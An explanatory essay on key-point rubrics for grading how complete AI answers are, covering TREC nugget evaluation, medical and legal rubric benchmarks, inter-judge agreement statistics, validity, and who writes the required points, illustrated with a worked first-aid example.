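# Who decides what an answer must cover: key-point rubrics and the measurement of completeness

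## Key-point rubrics and what they are meant to measure

A key-point rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A judge, either a person or a language model, decides whether the answer contains each item, and the share of items present is the answer's completeness score. The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have long used the same method at the TREC evaluations, where a listed item is called a "nugget". Developers of language models have adopted the method because many questions people ask these models have no single right answer that a program could compare with the output.

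Suppose someone asks, "I've just burned my hand on a hot pan. What should I do?", and a first-aid instructor lists five points that any good answer should contain. Answer A reads: "Hold it under the cold tap, and get your rings off before the hand swells. Then cover the burn loosely with cling film. Paracetamol will help with the pain." Answer B reads: "Run cool water over it for twenty minutes and take off any rings before it swells. Don't put ice or butter on it. If it blisters, prick the blisters with a needle and see a doctor."

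| Key point | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Cool the burn under running water | yes | yes |
| Take off rings before the hand swells | yes | yes |
| Keep ice and butter off it | no | yes |
| Cover it loosely with cling film | yes | no |
| See a doctor if it blisters | no | yes |
| Completeness | 3/5 = 0.6 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Answer B wins by a point, even though it includes advice to prick the blisters, which invites infection. Answer A contains no errors and includes a sensible remark about paracetamol. No item on the list covers pricking blisters or paracetamol, so neither affects the scores.

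Each item in the left-hand column is a key point, or a "criterion" in most rubrics for language models. The instructor is the rubric author. Many rubric authors also give each point a weight. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a collection of pairs, each made up of a statement and a number expressing its importance. Completeness, called recall in information retrieval, is then the total weight of the points found divided by the total weight of all the points listed. With equal weights, this is the share of points found, as in the table.

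The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Key-point rubrics are atomic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) instead has the judge rate completeness from 1 to 5 without a list of key points, so the judge must work out what the question required.

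### Completeness and correctness

Answer B shows why completeness needs a separate name from correctness. An answer can be free of errors and still omit something important, or cover everything important and still contain an error. Precision and recall, the standard measures in information retrieval, reflect this distinction. Precision falls when an answer includes something it should not, and recall falls when it omits something it should include.

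In medicine, omissions seem to be the larger problem. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, took 100 cases from electronic messages in which physicians had asked specialists for advice, and had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. They then scored the recommendations of 20 language models and 4 clinical search tools. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. For nearly every model, recall was worse than precision. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern: all six models tested had average omission-harm scores between 0.79 and 2.28, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for harm from what they did recommend. In both studies, someone had to decide which actions an answer should recommend before anyone could count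 omissions, so the results depend partly on how inclusive that list was.

Papers tend to define completeness more broadly than they measure it. *Thomson* (2026) defines it as how far a research report addresses everything needed to answer the question properly, but measures it by scoring the report against a rubric written for each query. Similarly, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the share of rubric items met on ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions, as a measure of completeness rather than surface correctness. These scores match the broader definition only if the rubrics list what a proper answer needs.

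Many rubrics also mix the two qualities by including penalties, so their totals no longer measure completeness alone. If the first-aid instructor adds an item that subtracts two points for advice to burst blisters, answer B falls from 0.8 to 0.4, below answer A.

### Where such rubrics are in use

Medical benchmarks have adopted the method on a large scale. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines three of them. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations, LiveMedBench has 16,702 criteria for 2,756 cases, and MentalHealthBench has 5,262 criteria, 39% of which are penalties. In law, the company Harvey released a benchmark called LAB in May 2026. It has more than 1,200 tasks and over 75,000 criteria, or roughly sixty per task (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*).

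Key-point rubrics are also commonly used to grade long research reports. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) uses ResearchRubrics, which has 2,593 expert-written criteria for 101 prompts, and DeepResearch Bench II, whose 9,430 criteria took more than 400 hours of expert review. Developers also use rubrics to produce rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Dhole (2026) notes in *RubricRAG* that in settings without strict verification, fine-grained rubrics have been used as rewards and have outperformed single-number rewards.

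### Four steps, each with a decision in it

The steps are always the same: write the list, weight it, check each point, combine the results. None of them is mechanical.

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that is absent from the rubric. Whoever writes the rubric therefore decides what can count. For *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, legal experts first agreed on general standards in eight categories and then wrote roughly nineteen criteria for each question, though another group of experts might have written different ones.

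A rubric can also give some key points more weight than others. If the instructor gives three points each to running water and seeing a doctor, and one to each of the others, answer A falls to 5/9, or 0.56, and answer B rises to 8/9, or 0.89. Not everyone would assign the same weights. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to the criteria that a panel judged less essential. A language model played all five personas on the panel, so the result shows that the experts and the model disagreed, but not which was right.

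The judge needs a rule for answers that contain only part of a point. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) instructs the judge to accept the same meaning in different words and to answer "no" when coverage is only partial. The judge in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead chooses among four verdicts, including "partially meets" and "contradicts". If the instructor had written "under running water for twenty minutes", answer A, which gives no time, would drop to 0.4 under the first paper's instructions, while the second paper's judge could record a partial match.

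The way the verdicts are combined can also change the result. *Thomson* divides items into required and helpful ones, and a helpful item enters the denominator only to the extent that the answer satisfies it, so an answer loses nothing by leaving one out. Suppose the water, the warning about ice and butter, and the doctor are required, while the rings and the cling film are helpful. Answer A meets one required and two helpful items and scores (1 + 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.6, as before. Answer B meets all three required items and one helpful one and scores (3 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 1.0, even though it doesn't mention covering the burn.

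### Reliability, kappa and tau

A rubric score depends on many decisions, so another judge, or the same judge on another day, might give a different one. Reliability is the extent to which repeated scoring gives the same result. Researchers can test it by changing the judge or by having a second author write a new list of key points. Changing the list is the more demanding test, because two judges who use the same list will both miss whatever it omits.

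The simplest measure of agreement between two judges is the percentage of verdicts on which they agree. This percentage overstates their agreement, because even two judges who guess will agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

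*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians each classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or about 0.52. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure of agreement corrected for chance, is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69. The correction is often larger with rubrics. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two language models applied the 931 criteria of ResearcherBench, a benchmark for research reports. They agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53.

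Kendall's tau instead measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the systems. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones.

Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges both ranked Google's research system first, OpenAI's second and Grok's third, so tau between their rankings is 1. The benchmark's original judge had put OpenAI's system ahead of Google's by a hundredth of a point. Three systems make only three pairs, so reversing this near-tie is enough to lower tau between the old ranking and the new one to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

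Tau also doesn't measure the size of the scores. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's judges gave OpenAI's system 0.62, and the other gave it 0.77. Dixit and Hosseini deliberately produced a similar effect by splitting criteria that bundled several requirements. Under one judge, the scores of six models on HealthBench Professional fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but the order within all 15 pairs stayed the same. A stable order is enough to show which model is ahead, but it is less useful for judging how complete the answers are.

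### Validity and its two threats

Two judges could apply the five-point burn list in perfect agreement and both prefer the answer with the needle. Reliability is necessary, but it doesn't establish what the score measures. That depends on validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. Completeness is what social scientists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains is a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Evaluators see only indicators of completeness and have to argue from those, but they often don't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

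In the classic account from educational testing, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) names two threats to validity and holds that both are present in every assessment.

Construct under-representation means that an assessment misses part of what it is supposed to measure. The burn list, for example, omits the advice to leave blisters alone, which a burned person needs. Such gaps may be very common. Dixit and Hosseini had a language model look for requirements that a HealthBench Professional conversation implied but its rubric lacked, and the model reported at least one in 97.7% of conversations. With a majority vote of five models, the figure was still 89.1%.

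These are models' opinions, which no physicians confirmed, and the five models often disagreed about where the flaws were (average kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of flaw). The same models agreed closely (0.74 to 0.88) on whether an answer met a given criterion, so they could apply a list consistently without agreeing on what was wrong with it. In Dixit and Hosseini's view, a physician's authorship may guarantee that a criterion is clinically correct, but not that the rubric measures well.

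The opposite fault, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, is that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Length is an obvious likely source. An answer that mentions forty things will match more of the listed points than one that mentions ten, whether or not it serves the reader better, which is why some scoring rules penalise length.

The irrelevant factor can also lower scores. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers fail it. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a possible modern counterpart. In this independent version of the legal benchmark, a model's document must have the exact filename specified, whereas Harvey's original accepts near misses. This requirement is irrelevant if the benchmark is meant to measure only legal analysis, but not if it is also meant to measure how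 well models follow instructions. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious".

A rubric can include superficial criteria and also leave out important ones. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that rubrics written by language models tend to focus on surface features, such as format and length, and neglect whether a task is feasible or safe.

### Validating an interpretation

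Messick thought that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test, which makes whether a given rubric is valid the wrong question. The educational-measurement scholar Michael Kane developed that position into a working method, the argument-based approach, which validates a particular interpretation or use of a score. He set it out most fully in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013).

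Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the approach to machine learning in four steps. Evaluators state the inference they want to draw from the score, specify the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. A rival account locates validity in the instrument itself, for instance in a causal link between the construct and the measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two as compatible because the rival account describes what validity is and the four-step approach describes how to establish it.

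Applied to answer B's 0.8, the method separates claims that are easy to confuse. The claim that B contains four of the five listed points assumes only that the judge read correctly. The claim that B is nearly complete also assumes that the five points are the right ones and matter about equally. Showing that the system behind B generally gives nearly complete first-aid advice would take many more questions, chosen to represent what people ask. The claim that people can rely on the system when they are hurt fails because of the needle. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide for medical educators, advises concentrating on the most questionable assumption in such a chain and treats the final decision as the most important inference.

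Results from the same rubrics can be read very differently depending on their intended use, as Harvey's benchmark shows. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report to a deal team that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal. Their benchmark therefore counts a task as done only if every criterion passes. In the launch results that Artificial Analysis published in July 2026, since replaced by a version with non-comparable scores, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual criteria and fully passed 14.2% of the tasks. A developer looking for weak spots can learn a lot from the share of criteria met, but a firm deciding whether to send a memo out unchecked needs the share of tasks fully passed.

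## Who writes the list of required points

People who write rubrics can list only what they already know or read before writing. The first-aid instructor's list left out the risk that a pricked blister can become infected. A burns nurse might have included it, but the person with the burned hand probably couldn't have, since people who already know about the risk have less reason to ask. Evaluations differ a good deal in whom they choose to write the list and what they give that person to read.

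### One assessor in place of the reader

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the TREC evaluations. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the main task of the 2003 question-answering track included definition questions alongside factoid and list questions. "Who is Colin Powell?" is a definition question, and a good reply has several parts, so a marker can't simply call it right or wrong. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, describes a pilot with 25 such questions, whose method the track then adopted. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) add how NIST handled the answers. Put together, the procedure was this:

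1. An assessor searched a set of news articles for a person or thing to ask about, wrote the question, and wrote a definition of one or two paragraphs.
2. The competing systems answered with lists of text fragments.
3. NIST pooled the answers and removed any sign of which system had produced which.
4. The assessor read the pool and wrote a list of nuggets, using the answers as well as the earlier research. A fact could go on the list only if the assessor could say yes or no to whether an answer contained it.
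5. The assessor marked some nuggets as vital, meaning that a definition had to contain them to be good. The rest were "okay": worth having, but not essential.
6. The assessor went back through every answer and marked where each nugget appeared, counting repeats once.

The assessor wrote the list for an imagined reader, an adult native speaker of English who reads US newspapers and wants to know more about a name or term. That one assessor's idea of what the reader needs was the standard for every system.

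For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor in the pilot listed six nuggets. The three vital ones were that Reeve was an actor, the accident, and the treatment. The other three were Reeve's campaigning on spinal cord injury, an autobiography, and campaigning on human embryo research. Superman, the role that made Reeve famous, isn't on the list, so an answer got no credit for mentioning it. The assessor had been reading systems' answers and news articles, and by then the news was probably more about Reeve's campaigning than the films.

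In the pilot, changing who wrote the list changed the systems' scores much more than their order. A second assessor wrote another list for each question, working from the same answers. The best of the eight systems scored 0.69 on the question authors' lists and 0.76 on the second assessors' lists (both figures include a penalty for length). Only one of the 28 pairs of systems changed places, so tau between the two rankings was (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. The two systems that swapped had been 0.006 apart.

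### Before or after reading the answers

Accounts of the 2003 procedure differ on whether the assessors used the systems' answers to write their lists. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Great Nugget Recall* that the assessors instead used documents they considered relevant. Voorhees describes them as reading the answers, which is probably right, because she worked at NIST and was reporting on the pilot itself, and Lin and Demner-Fushman also say the assessor read the answers.

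An assessor who reads the systems' answers before writing the list can include facts that nobody would have thought of in advance, but the list then depends on which systems took part. A fact that every system missed gets onto the list only if the assessor already knew it. Otherwise, no system loses credit for omitting it.

Reading answers first can also bias a rubric's author towards the points in a favoured answer. To guard against this, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had annotators write their criteria from the user's instruction alone. Two annotators each wrote a list of yes-or-no checks, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. This removes personal quirks, but also any good point that only one annotator thought of.

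A more basic difficulty with writing the list in advance is that people don't fully know what they want until they have seen some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". They watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write criteria for a language model's outputs and grade a sample of those outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading changed their criteria. They added new ones when they met a fault they hadn't expected, and reinterpreted old ones. Shankar and colleagues concluded that evaluators can't settle all their criteria before they judge any outputs. Nine people is a small sample, and the models were those of 2024, but the drift came from the participants, so there is little reason to think that better models would prevent it.

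If the criteria change during grading, earlier answers will have been marked against a different list from later ones. TREC mostly avoids this by having the assessor read everything and finalize the list before marking. This takes a lot of work and has to be repeated or extended when new systems come along.

Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *Pencils Down! Automatic Rubric-based Evaluation of Retrieve/Generate Systems*, proposed a loop in which one model drafts questions that a good answer should address and another grades the systems' answers against them. People then inspect the grades and rewrite, delete or add questions. Since a model does the grading, it can regrade all the answers whenever the list changes. Farzi and Dietz tested only the automatic parts and left the study with human judges for later.

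Their own example shows why the draft needs a human editor. For the query "When did rock'n'roll begin?", the model drafted five questions about the pioneering musicians, the major influences, the events that marked the beginning, the role of new technologies, and whether historians agree on an exact start. None of them simply asks for a date. Working only from the query, the model turned a narrow question into an outline for an essay. Judged against that list, an answer that gave only the date would look incomplete.

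### Experts, and the people who ask

The most labour-intensive approach is to have experts write everything. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of research reports, used no model drafts. One expert proposed a prompt and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third independently reviewed the result and made final changes. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt.

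Sharma and colleagues, however, use "expert" to mean someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks. These experts worked only on subjects they knew, but they were not specialists recruited for each prompt. Historical analysis is one of the benchmark's largest categories. A historian and an engineer who reads a lot of history could both write a sensible list for a history prompt, but the historian is more likely to know which popular explanation historians have abandoned.

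Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Those weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, because an answer that fails them is fundamentally flawed, and those weighted 3 or less are optional. Negative weights are for faults such as errors and irrelevance. This scale is similar to TREC's division into "vital" and "okay", but has finer steps.

Some criteria restate what the prompt asked for. Others are implicit: a well-informed person would expect them without being told. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an explanation of a medical treatment, which should mention side effects or costs even if the user didn't ask. Implicit criteria leave the most room for the personal judgement of whoever writes the list, because nobody can derive "costs" from the wording of the question. Failures on implicit requirements and on synthesis of sources together made up 45–50% of all failures among the three research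 systems tested. A fair part of the marks those systems lost therefore depended on what three reviewers thought an answer should include without being asked.

The people who ask the questions rarely have any say in what the list includes. Only they know why they want the answer and how much of it they know already. The questions for the TREC 2024 evaluation came from Bing's search logs. Whoever typed "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade" may have wanted two sentences for a school worksheet or a starting point for a dissertation, and an answer that was complete for one purpose would be poor for the other. But a list written by askers alone would leave out whatever they didn't know to ask about. Someone who has never burned a hand, for example, is unlikely to list taking off rings before the swelling starts. An obvious way to divide the work would be for askers to describe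 their purpose and experts to fill in the content.

### Drafts for people to edit

Writing lists by hand is slow, so NIST and its partners tried having a model write them for the TREC 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. Pradeep and colleagues built AutoNuggetizer, which carries out both steps of the TREC method, writing the list and checking answers against it.

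A model called UMBRELA first selects the passages it rates as at least related to the question from those that the systems found. GPT-4o then reads these passages and builds a list of nuggets, updating it as it goes. The list holds at most 30 nuggets of no more than twelve words each, with the most important first. In a separate pass, GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the top 20. Finally, GPT-4o reads each system's answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

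People still made decisions that shape such a list. They capped its length and instructed GPT-4o to "Prefer nuggets that provide more interesting information", without defining "interesting".

To check the results, NIST's assessors made lists in two other ways. On 36 topics, they edited a draft list of 30 nuggets from the program, which was deliberately more than they would need and came without importance labels. They could add, delete or merge nuggets while consulting the relevant documents. On another 20 topics, they wrote the list from scratch. In both cases, the assessor who made the list also judged the answers from 45 system runs by hand, without seeing the model's judgments.

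| | Edited drafts | Written from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 36 | 20 |
| Assessor's time per topic | about 1 hour | about 2.5 hours |
| Nuggets per topic, human list | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Nuggets per topic, model's list for the same topics | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| Share labelled vital, human list | 61.1% | 59.0% |
| Share labelled vital, model's list for the same topics | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| Tau between human and fully automatic rankings | 0.887 | 0.727 |

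The model wrote longer lists and called more of each list vital. The two tendencies compound. On the topics where people worked from scratch, they required about eight points per answer on average, while the model required about thirteen. Over all 301 topics in the track, the model labelled 72.5% of its nuggets vital. The same answer could therefore look a good deal less complete on the model's list, even if every point on both lists was reasonable. (How far people agree with one another about what is vital is a separate problem.)

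The human and automatic rankings agreed well, with a tau of 0.887. Ignoring ties, they differed on the order of roughly one pair of runs in eighteen. With lists written from scratch, tau was 0.727, and the rankings differed on about one pair in seven.

Pradeep and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the drop, the smaller number of topics and anchoring, which is the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. When they recalculated the result for edited drafts on only 20 topics, tau fell from 0.887 to 0.826, which accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.16 difference. Anchoring could matter because assessors who start from a model's draft may produce a list like the model's, and the rankings will then agree partly because the lists have a common origin.

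Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the edited and hand-written lists covered different topics, which may have differed in difficulty. Alternatively, the drafts may have reminded assessors of good points they would otherwise have forgotten. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour spent on each topic as a sign that the assessors weren't rubber-stamping the drafts. That is fair, but an editor can weigh every item in a draft carefully and still not notice what is missing. Giving the same topics to two groups of assessors, one with drafts and one without, would be a much better test. Sharma and colleagues rejected model drafts because of the risk of anchoring, but they didn't measure it either.

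Agreement was much weaker on individual topics. When Pradeep and colleagues ranked the runs separately for each topic and averaged the results, tau was between 0.360 and 0.539, depending on the lists and the score. At those values, the two methods ordered roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs of runs differently. Errors on single topics largely cancel out when a run's score is averaged over dozens of topics, but a user with one question gets no such averaging. Pradeep and colleagues call the automatic method inadequate for debugging individual answers.

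Much of the trouble on single topics came from automating the list. Keeping the edited human lists and automating only the checking of answers raised the average tau per topic from 0.490 to 0.662. This is an argument for evaluators with limited budgets to have people write the list and a model check the answers, especially since only the checking grows with each new system.

### Questions without an asker

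The following year's track gave people a smaller role at the start of the process. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) wanted requests several sentences long, which they call narratives. They couldn't find any ready-made, and having people write them was too cumbersome, so they used an automated process to turn clusters of related queries into 105 narratives. One cluster contained "Are professional athletes overpaid?" and "How does professional sports influence culture?". The resulting narrative is about the social impact of sport, "particularly concerning athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side", and about how changing equipment, training and mindset shape both athletes and the popularity of different sports.

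Upadhyay and colleagues next split each narrative into sub-narratives, the separate things it asks about. GPT-4.1 nano received the narrative and the original queries and proposed up to ten sub-narratives, labelling each vital or okay. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the list to remove overlaps. Human annotators reviewed every list and edited it where they thought necessary. Assessors graded a document "relevant" if it covered one sub-narrative and "perfectly relevant" if it covered four or more. The nuggets came from the relevant documents, and the organisers mapped them back to the sub-narratives to measure how much of the request an answer covered.

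A split like this makes it easier to notice a lopsided list of nuggets, such as one with twelve on pay and none on inclusion. But the split can be lopsided too. The published example for the sport narrative has nine sub-narratives, and one of them, "Societal impact of sports", seems to contain several of the others. The narrative covers how equipment, training and mindset affect the popularity of sports, but only equipment has a sub-narrative on popularity. Two models and a human reviewer didn't catch this. Since no real person wrote the narrative, there was nobody to ask whether the gap mattered.

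### A model working alone

Some evaluators use a model to write the list without human involvement. How well this works depends on the model, its input, and how the program selects from the points the model generates.

In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model read news documents in several languages, summarise each one, and write up to six question-and-answer pairs from each summary. Another model merged questions that meant the same thing, so that "305 feet" and "93 meters" could both answer one question about the Statue of Liberty. This produced far more points than a usable rubric can hold, so the program picked 20.

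Li and colleagues compared several automatic ways of picking required points, using 59 system submissions on 16 topics from a TREC 2025 track. They scored the submissions with each automatic list and with the human-written lists, using the same automatic judge throughout. Picking the points that came up most often in the documents gave a tau of 0.541 with the human-written lists, worse than the 0.591 from picking 20 points at random. Facts that many news reports repeat are apparently not the ones people consider essential. The best method, at 0.734, scored each point on 19 qualities, such as clarity, relevance and fit with the asker's goal and background. It was fully automatic, but it learned how to weight those qualities from examples of human-written points.

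The choice of model also made a large difference. The tau of 0.734 came from lists that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, and it fell to 0.319 when Llama 3.3 wrote them. Li and colleagues think the drop had less to do with the quality of the lists than with ten submissions whose scores were inflated when Llama wrote the rubric, because the system that produced them had also used Llama to predict nuggets before writing. Compared with fully human scoring, the two sets of lists did equally well overall (0.505), although Claude's lists ordered the top systems better. Human-written lists with the automatic judge reached only 0.578 on that comparison, so most of the disagreement with the human scores can't have come from the automatic lists.

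*RubricBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, is less favorable to model-written rubrics. It has 1,147 pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the judge has to pick the one people preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. Seven models judged the pairs without a rubric, then with one they had written themselves, and then with a human-written one. DeepSeek-v3.2's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 57.8% to 84.9%. For all seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with the human-written rubric than with the model's own.

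Sampling more rubrics did little to close the gap. GPT-4o-mini went from 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubrics, well above its best result with a full list of its own.

One of the test instructions was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human annotators required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked whether the arithmetic was correct, so it favoured an answer that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible, and the model's rubric penalised the answer that said so. In both cases the model had taken the request at face value and listed requirements for the finished calculation or code.

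These results probably exaggerate the problem, and the gap may well be smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that are hard for automatic judges, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted, so a judge without a rubric can do worse than chance. They also compared the lists directly and found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria that the models wrote matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call this share the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched criterion may be either irrelevant or a good point that the annotators missed or the senior reviewer removed.

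A model's output can also vary when it repeats the same task. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, November 2026) measures this variation in rubrics for software fixes. One model explores the code as it was before the fix and writes a weighted list of what any correct fix must do, and a second model checks proposed fixes against the list. On 100 tasks, Gerek and colleagues had the second model score the same fixes five times with one rubric, and then had the first model write three separate rubrics for each task.

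Repeating the judgement with the same rubric changed a fix's score by a standard deviation of 0.020, while writing a new rubric changed it by 0.081, about four times as much. Tau between rankings of four fixes to the same task was 0.96 when the rubric was fixed and about 0.74 when the rubrics differed. The instructions and the code were the same in both cases, so the only difference was which requirements the model happened to write down.

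An evaluator who reports only how consistently the judge applies one rubric therefore omits the larger source of variation. Gerek and colleagues treat the rubric as a sample from all the requirements that a maintainer of the code would recognise, and this is a helpful way to think about any list of key points. A different sample gives a different score, just as a different set of exam questions would. As with TREC's assessors, the effect is smaller in aggregate results. For each of the three sets of rubrics, a fix that passed the software's tests had, on average, a 0.82 to 0.84 chance of outscoring one that failed.

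The fourfold ratio comes from one kind of task and one pair of models, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

In another check that would be worth copying elsewhere, Gerek and colleagues scored the fix that the software's own developers had accepted for each of 500 tasks. If a rubric contained only things that a correct fix must do, those fixes should score close to 1. They averaged 0.81. Only 59 of the 500 met every criterion, and 47 scored below 0.5. Some of the accepted fixes may have been imperfect and some of the verdicts wrong, but many rubrics probably also included things that the task didn't require.

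### Physicians, guidelines and local practice

All these comparisons treat the human list as the standard and measure how closely a model can match it. In medicine, there is a dispute about whether expert opinion should be the standard.

The best-known case is OpenAI's HealthBench, for which 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote criteria. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that the criteria rest on those physicians' opinions rather than the best available evidence. Evidence-based medicine usually ranks individual expert opinion at the bottom and systematic reviews of trials near the top. Mutisya and colleagues argue that a rubric based on opinion can turn a physician's personal habits or regional customs into a standard for everyone. Dixit and Hosseini accepted that physician authorship may at least guarantee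 clinical correctness, but Mutisya and colleagues doubt this.

One proposal is to tie each criterion to a published clinical guideline, record the guideline's version, and give more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. Anyone can then look up why a point is on the list, and when a guideline changes, the evaluator knows which criteria to revise. Physicians who disagree about a criterion can check the guideline instead of deferring to whoever is more senior.

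But guidelines don't cover everything a good answer needs. They usually deal with one condition at a time, whereas patients often have several, and many questions concern areas where evidence is thin and the guideline rests on a committee's opinion. A treatment guideline may also include little on how to calm a frightened parent or when to ask for more information before advising. For those things, a physician's judgement may be the best source. Whoever writes the list still has to use judgement to decide which recommendations in a long guideline a particular question calls for.

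*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, combines published standards with specialists' judgment, an approach medicine could borrow. A panel of experts condensed 80 published standards from 20 fields, including reporting guidelines and the norms of academic publishing, into 101 rubric items that apply to every report. Such a list is stable and easy to defend, but it can't include what a report on a particular physics problem should contain. So for each of the 50 tasks, a specialist in the subject also listed the content that an adequate report must cover, and a second specialist from the same field looked for omissions.

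Neither source settles whose circumstances the list should reflect. In much of rural Kenya, a complete answer about a child with a fever should mention a malaria test, but in Norway it usually needn't unless the child has been travelling. Mutisya and colleagues are particularly concerned about low- and middle-income countries because the benchmark's coverage of neglected tropical diseases is sparse and local guidelines can differ from the advice the rubric rewards. They want rubrics to let local circumstances override a general criterion. Physicians from 60 countries contributed to the benchmark, but this is of limited help because only a few of them worked on the criteria for any single conversation.

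The burn list has the same problem on a small scale. It includes cling film, a familiar part of British first-aid advice, but an instructor elsewhere might have listed a clean, dry dressing instead. Answer B mentions neither, so it would lose the point under either list. Answer A would earn the point under the British list but might lose it under the other, depending on how strictly the judge read it.

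## How far experts agree on what is essential and what counts as covered

Two first-aid instructors can disagree about an answer on treating a burn in three ways. One may leave cling film off the list of key points because any clean dressing will do. Both may list it, but only one may think an answer is poor without it. Or both may require a covering but disagree on whether "wrap it in something clean" counts. Each disagreement can change the answer's score by the same amount, so you can't tell from the score which one occurred.

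Different kinds of expert disagreement need different remedies. When experts disagree about what belongs on the list, more lists are needed. When they disagree about how important the points are, more people need to label one list, which takes far less work. Clearer wording or a fuller question may help when they disagree about whether an answer contains a point.

### Which points belong on the list

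To measure agreement about what belongs on a list, an evaluator would have several experts independently write lists for the same question, then count the points they share. Very few evaluators have done this. Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, explain that NIST didn't try it when revising the TREC method because writing several lists from scratch would have taken too long, and someone would then have had to match their points. One assessor's list for Christopher Reeve might have "accident" where another's has "fell off a horse" and "was paralysed", and the evaluator would have to decide whether that is one match, two, or something in between.

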